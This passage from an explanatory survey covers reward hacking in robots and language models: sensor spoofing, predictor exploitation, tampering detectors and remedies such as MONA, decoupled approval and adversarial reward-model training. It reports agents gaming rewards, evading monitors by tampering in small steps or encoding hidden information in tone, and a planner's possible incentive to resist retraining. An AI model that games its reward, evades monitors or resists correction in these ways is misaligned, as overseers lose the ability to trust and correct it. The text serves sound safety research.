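Observation error can occur without tampering. Suppose the robot's arm happens to block the camera's view of the box after the diamond has rolled away. A judge who sees only the arm might give a 50% chance of success, which makes the observation error 0.50, but the cause is ordinary occlusion. To call an error sensor spoofing, we must show that the agent's own actions made a failure look like success and that they took the relation between the world and the image outside the intended range. Fog on the lens doesn't qualify because the agent didn't cause it, and an arm making its normal movements doesn't qualify because it keeps that relation within the range.

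Lang and colleagues give a software example that is harder to classify. An assistant installs a program while the user reads a log. The assistant can redirect error messages so the user never sees them. A clean log could then mean that the assistant left the system alone or that it hid a failed installation. If the user interprets clean logs optimistically, training on the user's feedback rewards hiding the errors. The assistant causes the observation error, but programmers often discard error messages for ordinary reasons, so whether this is spoofing depends on what the designer intended the log to show.

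Emmons and colleagues offer a test that doesn't require an intended range. An action interferes with observations if another available action has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gives the person a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if some fixed, possibly random procedure could produce the second from the first, but not the reverse. If the robot can put the diamond down equally well with its arm in or out of the camera's line of sight, then blocking the view is interference.

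This test works well for the arm, and it would probably count against the assistant that hides its error messages. It is harder to apply to the photograph. A photograph on the lens is part of the state of the world, so strictly speaking no other action has the same effect. We would have to compare only the effects that matter for the task, such as the diamond's position, and the designer would again have to decide which effects those are.

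Interference is also not always bad. Emmons and colleagues prove that even an assistant that fully shares the person's goal must sometimes interfere to get the best result, for example to communicate something only it knows. The test can therefore show that the agent reduced what the person could see, but not that it created a false success.

### Tampering or gaming

The literature doesn't agree on whether sensor spoofing and predictor exploitation belong in the same category. Leike and colleagues classify spoofing as reward tampering and exploitation as reward gaming. They separate the two because a better predictor can in principle solve gaming, whereas tampering "might require a different set of solutions", such as more secure hardware and software. Their tampering category also covers changes to the predictor's code and to the memory location that holds the reward.

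Everitt and colleagues, on the other hand, call tampering with the reward function's input "a specific variety of gaming", because the reward function stays intact and a false input fools it. Yet they also list input tampering as one of two kinds of reward tampering, which their introduction says excludes gaming. These statements are consistent only if "gaming" has two meanings. The broad meaning covers any unearned reward from an unaltered reward function, and the narrow one also requires accurate inputs. Tom Everitt is an author of both papers, and I suspect the disagreement is mostly loose wording.

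Terms vary in later work too. Roger and colleagues treat measurement tampering as a type of specification gaming, their term for behaviour that looks good by an imperfect measure but isn't what the designer wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts failures by what the agent exploits. It places a reward model's blind spots at the "evaluator level" and observation channels and camera-angle tricks at the "environment level", a division similar to that of Leike and colleagues.

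*RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, uses "reward tampering" only for changes to the mechanism that computes the reward, such as rewriting a grading function so that it always returns a pass. It classifies the manipulation of timings as "evaluation gaming". A coding agent that replaces the clock with a constant is therefore tampering by Leike and colleagues' definition but gaming by that of *RH-Detect*.

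The choice of name can lead an engineer to the wrong repair. An engineer who calls the photograph gaming, and has read that a better predictor solves gaming, may collect thousands more labelled images and raise the photograph's score from 0.98 to 1.00. Everitt and colleagues' broad label is still defensible if a "better predictor" can also be one that receives different inputs. A predictor that receives the robot's full history could give no reward to any attempt in which the robot taped something over the lens.

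This overlap appears in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which classifies reward hacking by the repair required. If the reward is flawed, the designer should usually change what earns reward. If the environment allows too much, the designer should fix its bugs or enforce the missing constraints. *AI Finds A Way* calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the constraints define the task together. The photograph is an example, because a designer could either put the lens out of reach or withhold reward when the history shows the taping.

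The name also affects what a safety claim covers. If a developer reports that an agent never engaged in reward tampering, a reader who uses the term as Leike and colleagues do will conclude that the agent never faked a sensor reading. But under the definition in *RH-Detect*, the report could be true even if the agent faked its running time in every test.

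## Remedies for spoofed observations

A reward predictor that sees only the camera's image cannot detect a perfect photograph over the lens. Let *s*₁ be a state with the diamond in the box, and *s*₂ a state with an empty box and a photograph over the lens. If the camera delivers the same image in both, then

*O*(*s*₁) = *O*(*s*₂), and so *R*(*O*(*s*₁)) = *R*(*O*(*s*₂))

for every reward predictor *R*, however large it is and however many examples it learned from. A committee of predictors doesn't help, because each member gives the two states the same score. A predictor that reports its own uncertainty will be equally uncertain about both.

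Lowering the image's score doesn't help either. Suppose the robot receives a penalty of 0.5 for the time and effort of fetching the diamond and 0.15 for taping up the photograph. Both actions produce the same image, which the predictor scores at *x*. The net reward is then *x* − 0.5 for fetching the diamond and *x* − 0.15 for taping up the photograph, so the photograph yields 0.35 more for any *x*. If the designer cut *x* below 0.15, the robot would have no reason to tape up the photograph or to fetch the diamond.

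The argument applies only when the images are identical. A real print might have visible dots or a little glare, and a predictor that penalises these flaws makes spoofing harder, but only until the robot finds a good enough print. A more lasting remedy has to give the predictor information besides the image, or change how the agent learns from its rewards.

### Scoring the whole history

The two images may be identical, but the robot did different things to produce them. Everitt and colleagues build a remedy on this difference, following a suggestion by Leike and colleagues. They claim that if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, then some reward function of the whole history of actions and observations avoids the spoofing problem. The proof is short:

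1. Take a deterministic policy that performs the task. Given the same past, it always chooses the same action.
2. After each step, compare every action in the history with the one that this policy would have chosen.
3. Pay a reward for as long as all the actions match, and nothing after the first mismatch.

An agent that maximises this reward has to follow the policy, which does the task. In the rocks and diamonds grid, the reward function would give a reward only if the agent moves one step up, then one step right, and then stops. An agent that heads for the fake-diamond tile loses its reward at the first wrong step, whatever it observes later.

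The policy has to be deterministic because a single history can show only that a random policy might have chosen the agent's actions, not that the agent was following it. The environment can be random, since the policy can react to what the agent observes. The agent must then observe enough to do the task, so Everitt and colleagues call the assumption that such a policy exists weak but "not entirely trivial".

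They also call the solution "perhaps impractical", because a designer who can specify the right policy could install it directly. A useful reward function has to recognise success even when the agent reaches it by a route nobody planned. With four possible actions, there are about a trillion sequences of 20 actions, and in a predictable environment the reward function in the proof accepts only one of them. A learned reward predictor would have to judge any sequence the agent might try, including ways of spoofing that never appeared in its training data.

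The argument about identical images also applies to identical histories. Suppose the robot's log records only the commands sent to its arm, and the same command sometimes brushes past a loose photograph and sometimes knocks it in front of the lens. If the camera shows a diamond in both cases, the histories are identical and no function of the history can tell the two cases apart. A more detailed log that included the force on the arm might distinguish them.

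### Scoring the agent's beliefs

A long history is awkward to score, but an agent that plans ahead often keeps a summary of it, called a belief state. The belief state holds whatever the agent's predictive model needs from the past to forecast future observations. It might be a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world, or the internal state of a neural network. Everitt and colleagues credit Bill Hibbard (2012) with proposing to give the reward function this belief state instead of the camera image.

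When the robot tapes up the photograph, the camera shows a diamond. But a good predictive model will still forecast that the camera would show an empty box if somebody removed the tape. The belief state therefore gives a high probability to the box being empty, and the reward stays low.

This works only if the model keeps track of the diamond. Training it to predict observations encourages this only if some possible future observation would reveal where the diamond is. In rocks and diamonds, adding a fifth fake clears the agent's view, so the real positions still affect its predictions. If the robot glued the photograph in place and no sensor could ever see into the box again, the model could stop tracking the diamond and predict just as well.

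A harder problem arises when the predictive model changes, because a new model may encode the same belief differently. Suppose the belief state is a pair of numbers, the probability that the diamond is in the box followed by the probability that it isn't, and the reward equals the first number. With the photograph up, the robot is 98% sure that the box is empty, so its belief state is (0.02, 0.98) and its reward is 0.02. Engineers then retrain the model, and the new version happens to store the two probabilities in the opposite order. The same belief is now (0.98, 0.02), so the reward rises to 0.98 even though the robot is still 98% sure that the box is empty.

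This would be easy to notice with two labelled numbers. But a neural network's belief state may consist of thousands of unlabelled numbers, and further training can rearrange them in less obvious ways.

A planner that foresees such a change may try to prevent it, since its future self would otherwise pursue a different goal. This could give it a reason to resist training that would improve its forecasts. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by having the planner assume that its current predictive model will choose all its future actions. Such a planner has no incentive to preserve or alter the model, as long as the reward function is fixed and the model has no direct effect on the world. Engineers still have to make sure the reward function can read each new model's beliefs.

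A belief state is computed from the history, so it can't contain more information than the history does. A reward function that uses the full history could therefore recognise any task that one using beliefs can. Scoring beliefs is mainly a convenience, and it depends on reading them correctly. If the reward function misinterprets some belief states, the agent can score highly by getting into them.

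### Adding sensors

Adding sensors also gives the predictor more information. Suppose the robot earns 1 if every sensor shows success and 0 otherwise. Honest work still subtracts 0.5, for a net gain of 0.5, and each spoofed sensor subtracts 0.15.

| Number of sensors | Cost of spoofing them all | Net gain from spoofing | Net gain from honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
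| 3 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Spoofing three sensors is still worthwhile, but spoofing four is not. Harder tasks require more sensors. If the effort of honest work were 0.8, the designer would need six.

The table covers the case where the robot has to spoof each sensor separately. If a single device feeds all the sensors instead, and the robot can take control of it for 0.3, spoofing brings 0.70 however many sensors there are. A painted model of the box might have the same effect if the robot could place it in front of every camera. The designer therefore has to work out the easiest way to fool all the sensors together, which is difficult because the robot may find a way that the designer missed.

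Unreliable sensors also weaken the scheme. If each sensor correctly registers a real success 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four do so only 81% of the time. The expected gain from honest work then falls to 0.31, below the 0.40 from spoofing all four, assuming the spoofs always work. The designer could reward the robot when any three sensors register success, which would raise the honest gain to 0.49. But the robot would then need to spoof only three, for a gain of 0.55. If the designer added a fifth sensor and required any four to register success, honest work would again have the higher expected gain, 0.48 compared with 0.40 for spoofing.

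The robot loses even less reward per delivery if the spoof lasts. If it leaves four photographs up for ten deliveries, it loses 0.60 once and nets 9.4, compared with 5 from ten honest deliveries.

Occasional inspections can make up for this. Suppose the robot must set up its spoof again for each delivery, and somebody opens the box after one delivery in ten and withholds the reward if the box is empty. The expected gain from spoofing three sensors falls from 0.55 to 0.45, so three sensors are now enough to favour honest work. The inspector must choose the deliveries unpredictably, or the robot can work honestly when it expects an inspection and spoof the other deliveries.

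### Detecting tampering from inside a model

Using several sensors can also leave evidence of a failed spoof, because the readings disagree if a robot fools only three of four cameras. Roger and colleagues built their 2023 benchmarks to test whether a detector could learn from such evidence without labelled examples of successful tampering.

Each benchmark has a trusted set of simple cases, in which the measurements match the truth, and an untrusted set of harder ones, in which they may not. A language model learns to predict the measurements from a description of the case. The researchers then use the model's internal state to build a detector, which should give higher scores to real successes than to fakes with the same positive measurements. This is possible in principle because the model's input contains information that the measurements leave out. In the vault programs, for example,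 it includes the line of code that replaces the shine measurement.

| Dataset | What the detector must determine | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether the diamond is still there | Shine, hardness, printed description | Four techniques clearly beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story really meets its profit target | Bank's website, call to the bank, analysis of transactions | The best technique beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
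| Text properties | Whether a text meets a condition that triggers three edits | Signs of each edit in the revised text | The best technique beat the baselines but fell well short of training on true labels |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | Results of its test cases | No technique clearly beat the baselines |

The paper gives conflicting accounts of the diamond result. According to its summary, the four techniques come close to the performance of a detector trained on the true labels, but according to its results section, none of them do.

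The best technique on the stories and the edited texts looks for traces of failed tampering. A small classifier learns to tell apart the model's internal states in two kinds of cases: those where the measurements disagree and those that are trusted. It may also detect successful tampering, if that leaves similar traces even though all the measurements agree. In the programming dataset, a failed test usually just means the program is bad, so the classifier has little evidence of tampering to learn from.

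These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. Roger and colleagues wrote or generated the fakes in advance and did not test the detectors against an agent learning to evade them.

An earlier experiment suggests this is a serious omission. It used the simulated 3D world from *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), where an agent collects apples and reads its reward from the distance between two blocks. The agent can change the reward it receives by pushing the blocks.

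In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to detect this tampering. On an agent that had not trained against it, the detector caught every episode with tampering. They then trained a new agent with a penalty for suspected tampering and ended the episode whenever the detector put the probability of tampering above 50%. The new agent tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without triggering the detector. It had learned to alternate between the two blocks and move each one a little at a time.

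Later work found a language model evading a monitor in a similar way. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summaries alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, although nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. The model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and the monitor almost never penalised these summaries. The monitor may not have caused the concealment, though, because the model still concealed nationality in one run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning it.

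A designer can keep a detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to deploy the finished agent, as Uesato and colleagues suggest. The agent then gets no training signal for evading the detector. But if the designer keeps retraining agents until one passes, this selection may favour an agent that the detector misses.

### Blocking the camera in small steps

Farquhar and colleagues proposed a remedy that doesn't require anyone to detect tampering. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it, so an action that prepares a spoof gets credit for the spoof's later reward. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), gives the action credit only for

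*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose the diamond robot can either step towards the diamond or pick up the photograph. Neither action changes the camera's image, so the immediate reward is 0 for both. Ordinary training eventually favours the photograph, because taping it up brings a reward more reliably than fetching the diamond. Under MONA, the overseer might give the step towards the diamond an approval of 0.7 and picking up the photograph 0. The overseer can withhold approval because it sees no way in which the photograph helps, even if it doesn't guess that the robot could use the photograph to cheat.

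They tested the method on a blocked sensor in a small grid called Camera Dropbox, where the agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each delivered box adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. If the agent first pushes a box into the camera's line of sight, the camera misses the delivery, and the agent can push both boxes into the hole. The second delivery makes this more rewarding as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

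The blocked camera hides a real delivery instead of showing a false one, so blocking it isn't sensor spoofing as defined here. But the incentive has the same structure, because blocking the camera earns nothing at first and makes a larger reward possible later.

The researchers computed each agent's policy by value iteration, a standard method for finding the best actions in a small environment. They varied the agent's horizon, which is the number of steps of future reward it took into account, and took the approval scores from a policy that did the task as intended. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent delivered one box without blocking the camera. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera.

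They then added random noise to the approval scores to imitate a worse overseer. Noisier approval made the one-step agent less consistent, and the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, at some intermediate horizon the agent performed well without blocking the camera. In the grid, the researchers could find that horizon because they could see which agents had blocked the camera. A designer who can't detect tampering would have to choose the horizon another way.

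An agent trained with MONA will generally earn less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way. In Camera Dropbox this is desirable, because the extra reward comes from cheating. But MONA can also keep an agent from learning a good strategy when that strategy makes no sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it low approval.

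The loss in performance depends on the approval scores. If they come from an expert's policy and correctly value the position after each action, the agent will do at least as well as the expert, and if that policy is optimal, the agent will be optimal too.

In another experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write very easy tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on tests it hadn't written. In early 2025, the researchers still advised against using MONA on existing systems, for which they thought monitoring was probably enough.

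MONA also fails if approval depends on real outcomes. In a version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decisions a frozen copy of the model made from each summary. The new model learned to influence the copy through the tone of the summary, and the cheating came back. The diamond robot would have the same problem if its overseer approved of picking up photographs because earlier robots that did so earned high scores.

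MONA also does not help against a spoof that takes only one step. If the robot has a single command for covering the lens with the photograph, that command immediately produces the high-scoring image, and training reinforces it. The designer can divide the robot's behaviour into smaller steps, but a robot that happens to be holding the photograph beside the lens is still one step from the reward.

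### Asking about actions the agent does not take

Uesato and colleagues observed this kind of opportunism in their apple-collecting agents. Agents trained on the supervisor's immediate approval didn't seek out the reward blocks but tampered with those they came across. The researchers' remedy, decoupled approval, has the agent choose two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's answer.

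Suppose an agent can either work or tamper. The supervisor scores working at 1 and tampering at 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent then reads. If the agent asks about the action it takes, it reads 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose it chooses the action it takes and the action it asks about independently at random, with equal probability. It tampers half the time, which adds an average of 5 to the answers about either action. The average reading is 6 for questions about working and 5 for questions about tampering, so it learns to work.

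In one task, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent tampered in 78% of episodes. An agent trained on immediate approval did so in 18%, and adding decoupling reduced this to 6%. Most of the improvement came from immediate approval. An agent with a secure reward also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, so approval from a human supervisor might not work as well.

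Decoupled approval is less suited to a corrupted observation. The blocks in *REALab* store the feedback, which corresponds to the score on its way to the optimiser, whereas the photograph misleads the supervisor before any score is given. The mathematical guarantee also holds only if tampering adds the same amount to every action's score. But a supervisor who sees a diamond in the box may think the job is done, and so score fetching the diamond lower and standing still higher.

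The benefit of asking early does carry over. If the robot asks before taping a photograph over the lens, the supervisor can judge the proposal without being misled by the photograph.

### Do these remedies also stop predictor exploitation?

Most remedies for spoofed observations do not prevent predictor exploitation, because they improve or protect the evidence, while the pattern of light from the foil and lamp exploits errors in how the predictor scores it. Suppose the designer adds three cameras and feeds all four images to one learned reward predictor. The reference judge would see no diamond in any of them, but the predictor might still overrate some combination of four blotchy images, and the optimiser now has more combinations to search. Using a separate predictor for each camera would make the system harder to fool if all four had to agree, but predictors trained on similar examples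 are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

Scoring the history has a similar weakness and can turn sensor spoofing into predictor exploitation. Once the predictor's input includes the log of the robot taping up the photograph, the reference judge sees the log too and marks the attempt as a failure. If the predictor still gives a high score, the fault is now a predictor error. This is progress, because further training can correct it. The reward function in Everitt and colleagues' proof would stop both failures, but only by prescribing every action in advance.

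If the reward predictor scored the robot's beliefs and read them correctly, the foil would be useless, because the robot would know that the box was empty. But optimisation would then favour belief states that the predictor overrates. A tampering detector might detect a mismatch between the blotchy image and a second sensor's reading, but the detector is also a learned model that an agent in training can exploit, as the apple-collecting agent did.

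MONA is a partial exception because it works the same way whatever inflates the later score. Fetching the foil and moving the lamp earn no immediate reward, and an overseer who sees no use for them will not approve them. But MONA offers no protection when a single action produces the overrated input, as when a language model gives a flattering answer or an image generator delivers a finished picture. If the overseer's approval comes from a learned model, the agent can also exploit that model's errors one step at a time. Decoupling would not prevent this, because a model that overrates an action will do so whether the agent takes the action or only asks about it.

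## Remedies for a reward predictor that misjudges its inputs

A person can tell from the image alone that the pattern of light shows no diamond, so the designer can catch predictor exploitation without an extra sensor. The designer still needs a way to pass that judgement on to the reward predictor, or to keep the optimiser away from images the predictor misjudges.

### Labelling what the optimiser finds

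An optimiser that searches for high scores will turn up the predictor's mistakes, and the designer can use them as training data. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, did this with a method called VICE. It starts from a user's examples of success and then repeats three steps:

1. The robot acts, and the software records every state it reaches.
2. A classifier learns to separate the user's successes from the recorded states, which all count as failures.
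3. The policy trains on the score from the updated classifier.

If the robot discovers the blotches, they enter the training set as failures without anybody having to look at them.

Real successes enter the set as failures too, which sounds like a serious flaw. Suppose the classifier trains on 100 of the user's images and 100 of the robot's, of which 90 show blotches and 10 show a diamond in the box. Of the 110 images with a diamond, 100 count as successes, so a well-fitted classifier gives such an image a probability of 0.91. It gives the blotches a probability near 0. Once the robot succeeds every time, the figure for a diamond falls to 0.50, which is still far above the blotches. Fu and colleagues correct for this fall by giving the classifier a special form:

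*D*(*s*, *a*) = e^*f*(*s*, *a*) / (e^*f*(*s*, *a*) + *π*(*a* | *s*))

Here *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy takes action *a* in state *s*. The reward is the learned part, *f*, which in theory approaches the logarithm of the probability of success.

VICE learns what success looks like from the user's examples alone, and with images it usually needed around 50,000. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) needed only 80 per task on a real robot, because the robot could also ask the user about images it had collected. At fixed intervals, it shows the user the image with the highest predicted probability of success since the last question, and the user answers whether it shows success. The more usual approach of asking about the images on which the classifier is least certain worked poorly here, because the aim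 was to remove false successes, and only images with high scores can be false successes.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE alone | Questions alone | VICE with questions | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% | 25 |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50 |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% | 75 |

Each percentage is a success rate over ten attempts, so the intermediate figures are rough, but the gap between the fixed classifier and the combined method is clear. In the mug task, the user answered one question for every 250 steps the robot took.

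In the combined method, a "no" from the user changes nothing, because every state the robot reaches is already a negative example. A "yes" adds the image to the list of successes. The user's answers therefore kept the classifier from rejecting successes that looked different from the original 80, while VICE dealt with the exploits.

These robots' mistakes were also easy to undo, since someone could put back a mug that a robot had pushed off course. New labels come too late if a planner's first real attempt at an exploit does irreparable damage. One stricter variant saves a copy of the policy before each stretch of training. If people find that the policy has learned an exploit, the designer restores the copy, retrains the predictor on the new labels and repeats the stretch, so that the final policy was never rewarded for the exploit. This would probably take many more labels, and it wouldn't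 repair any damage the policy had already done.

With a planner, people can sometimes label the exploit before it happens. The planner predicts an image of blotches before the robot touches the foil, and a person who sees it can reject the plan. This requires the prediction to be right and someone to check every plan that could do serious harm. On the Wall task, most of the failing plans that Tian and colleagues examined had predicted endings that looked realistic.

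### Distrusting uncertain scores

Another approach is to identify inputs that the predictor is likely to misjudge, without correcting the predictor itself. The designer trains several reward predictors on different samples of the data, or from different random starting points, and treats disagreement among them as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. The designer can then lower the reward when the predictors disagree, which is called "pessimism". This is commonly done by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation of their scores from the mean.

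Suppose three predictors score a real success and two patterns of light, and the designer subtracts one standard deviation.

| Observation | Three scores | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in the box | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Pattern that fools one predictor | 7.0, 3.0, 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Pattern that fools all three | 6.9, 7.0, 7.1 | 7.0 | 6.9 |

Averaging alone would still rank the pattern that fools one predictor above the diamond, while pessimism ranks it below. Nothing in the last row would make the optimiser avoid that case.

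Shared mistakes are the main limit on ensembles. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews experiments in which cautious ways of combining scores substantially reduced exploitation, particularly when the training labels were noisy. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. Even separately pretrained members made some of the same mistakes.

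A single predictor can also indicate uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes that it output a probability distribution over rewards, from which a formula computes one cautious value for the optimiser. *From Curiosity to Caution* adapts a technique devised to reward exploration. One network learns to reproduce another's outputs on familiar inputs, so large errors suggest that an input is unfamiliar. The original technique adds a bonus for unfamiliar inputs, which the adapted version replaces with a penalty. *From Curiosity to Caution* proves that the penalty helps when selecting the best of several candidates, though in a setting that it calls a simplified abstraction and not a realistic model.

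All of this assumes that a model is more uncertain when it is more likely to be wrong. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) describes a case in which penalising uncertainty appeared to backfire. Its subtitle includes the claim that model uncertainty "fails as a risk signal", but the experiment was narrower than that claim. A simulated robot crossed a flat arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it sensed with 32 laser beams. At each step, a planner compared 50 action sequences by their predicted distance from the goal plus a risk penalty. One version of the penalty measured disagreement among several world models about where a sequence would lead. Another used a small network trained on past crashes to predict collisions, and a third used the shortest predicted distance to an obstacle.

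| Weight of the penalty | Disagreement among world models | Learned collision predictor | Distance to nearest obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 1% |

The figures are collision rates over 200 episodes. The rise from 26% to 34% means 16 more crashes, which would be borderline in a simple significance test. The gap between 34% and 14% is much less likely to be due to chance. Wang's explanation is that the penalty steered the robot towards places where its movements were predictable, and a narrow corridor can be both predictable and dangerous.

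This experiment tested whether uncertainty about what will happen next is a good proxy for danger; it did not involve a reward predictor's uncertainty. Wang limits the finding to partially observable environments with hard constraints, such as avoiding collisions, and argues that the paper's principles also apply to language models but does not test this. The paper still gives sound practical advice, which is to measure on held-out cases whether a warning signal predicts the failure before using it as a penalty.

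In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested whether disagreement between reward predictors for a language model indicates low-quality answers. They trained two predictors that differed only in their random seeds, and used a larger predictor as the standard of quality. On ordinary answers, disagreement between the two had almost no relation to quality (a correlation of −0.05). On answers from an attacker that had searched for disagreement, the correlation was −0.70. Disagreement therefore helps to find the worst exploits, but penalizing it on every answer mostly adds noise to the scores of ordinary ones. In an earlier experiment by Gleave and Irving, described in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, choosing examples to label by ensemble uncertainty did no better than choosing them at random.

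A penalty on unfamiliar inputs has drawbacks even when the detector works. If somebody paints the box green, genuine deliveries look unfamiliar and receive less reward. A robot that can affect its surroundings then has an incentive to keep them as they were during training, which was never part of the task. Detecting that an image is unfamiliar is easier than predicting its reward, but the optimiser will search for unfamiliar images that the detector misses.

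### Limiting the search

A designer can also leave the predictor alone and restrict what the optimiser may do. In training language models, the usual restriction is a penalty for moving away from the policy that training started from. The policy maximises

E[*R*(*x*, *y*)] − *β* KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀)

where *R*(*x*, *y*) is the predictor's score for output *y* given prompt *x*, *π* is the policy in training and *π*₀ is the starting policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(*π*(*y* | *x*) / *π*₀(*y* | *x*)) over the outputs of *π*. It is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as *π* comes to favour outputs that *π*₀ rarely produced. The number *β* sets the strength of the penalty.

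The policy that maximises this expression multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(*R*/*β*) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the starting policy gives a good answer with a score of 5 half the time, and an overrated answer with a score of 10 once in a million. With *β* = 1, good answers still outnumber overrated ones by about 3,400 to 1 after training. With *β* = 0.25, overrated answers outnumber good ones by about 970 to 1. The penalty protects against the exploit in the first setting and gives almost no protection in the second, but a designer who cannot recognise the exploit can't tell which setting is safe. Kwa and colleagues showed that the penalty can fail altogether if the predictor's errors have heavy tails.

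A strong penalty also holds back improvement, because it makes an excellent answer that the starting policy almost never gives as hard to reach as an exploit. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies training on answers that an automatic checker accepts, some of them correct and some not. In one experiment, training with little penalty reduced the exploitative share, and raising *β* to 0.3 cancelled the reduction and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting policy's mix of good and bad accepted answers, which helps only when training would otherwise make that mix worse. This happened under other conditions in the same work, where the exploitative share rose from 5% to 100%.

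*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a policy close to its reference while it learns from fixed data can make exploitation worse when the policy later trains against a live reward predictor.

Planners need a different kind of restriction. A standard planner draws its first candidate actions from a normal (Gaussian) distribution unrelated to how robots move. A four-legged robot therefore receives independently chosen commands for its eight joints, which make it twitch instead of step. The world model learned from recordings of coordinated movement, so its predictions for twitches are unreliable. In *Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the world model learns a compact code, or "skill", for each short sequence of recorded actions. Training pulls these codes towards a standard Gaussian. The planner then draws codes from that Gaussian, and a decoder turns each one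 into actions that resemble those recorded in the robot's current state.

They prove a limit on how wrong the world model can be about such candidates. Let *e*(*s*, *l*) be the error in predicting the result of skill *l* in state *s*, and let *B* be the largest possible error. Let *q* be the distribution of skills in the training data for that state, and *π*₀ the distribution from which the planner draws its first candidates. Then

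E over *π*₀ [*e*(*s*, *l*)] ≤ E over *q* [*e*(*s*, *l*)] + *B* √(½ KL(*q* ‖ *π*₀))

The average error on the planner's first candidates is at most the average error on familiar skills plus an amount that shrinks to zero as the two distributions converge. If *B* is 2 and the divergence is 0.02, the extra error is at most 0.2.

The guarantee covers only a single prediction step, which spans four actions in these experiments, and only the planner's initial candidates. Once the planner narrows its search around the best-scoring candidates, the distribution changes and the bound no longer applies directly. The plans on Wall went wrong at this stage. The bound also limits only the average error. If 15 of 300 candidates have the maximum error of 2 and the rest have none, the average is 0.1, and a search for the best predicted result may well select one of those 15.

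The method still raised average success from 42% to 62% on four standard tasks with goals 80 steps away. In a maze, the four-legged robot reached goals two cells away in 38% of attempts, up from 0.4%. These gains show that planners do better when they propose familiar movements, but success rates don't measure how much of the earlier failure came from exploited errors. The experiments also did not test a trained reward predictor, because the planner's score was the distance to a goal image. A robot whose recordings include moving lamps could still use that familiar skill to arrange a lamp so that it makes blotches.

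### Training the predictor against attacks

Instead of waiting for the policy to find exploits, a designer can train an attacker to find them earlier. Bukharin and colleagues did this for predictors that score a language model's answers. Their attacker is itself a language model, and it trains on the reward

*R*₁ − *λR*₂

whenever the target predictor's score *R*₁ is above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt. Here *R*₂ is the score from a second predictor, and *λ* is a weight of about 10. Answers that don't reach the average earn much less. The attacker therefore learns to write answers that the target likes and the second predictor strongly dislikes.

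It worked against three of the best openly available predictors of the time and exposed a different weakness in each. Four people judged 50 examples per method without knowing which method had produced which answer.

| Reward predictor | What it overrated | Attacks that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Answers that repeat the prompt | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% |
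| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Answers without punctuation | 79% |

To repair a predictor, the researchers added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as better and an attack marked as worse. They then trained a new predictor from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds of this, the attack stopped working. Policies trained on the repaired predictor kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on a conventional one. In a controlled test, however, the best policy reached during training was only slightly better, so the repair mainly delayed the point at which policies began to get worse.

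The whole procedure took 672 hours of processor time, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks resembled one another. The method also needs the second predictor to be right where the target is wrong. If both overrate an answer, training does not push the attacker to write it. If the second predictor underrates a good answer, the attack data will train the target to make the same mistake, since no person checks the labels.

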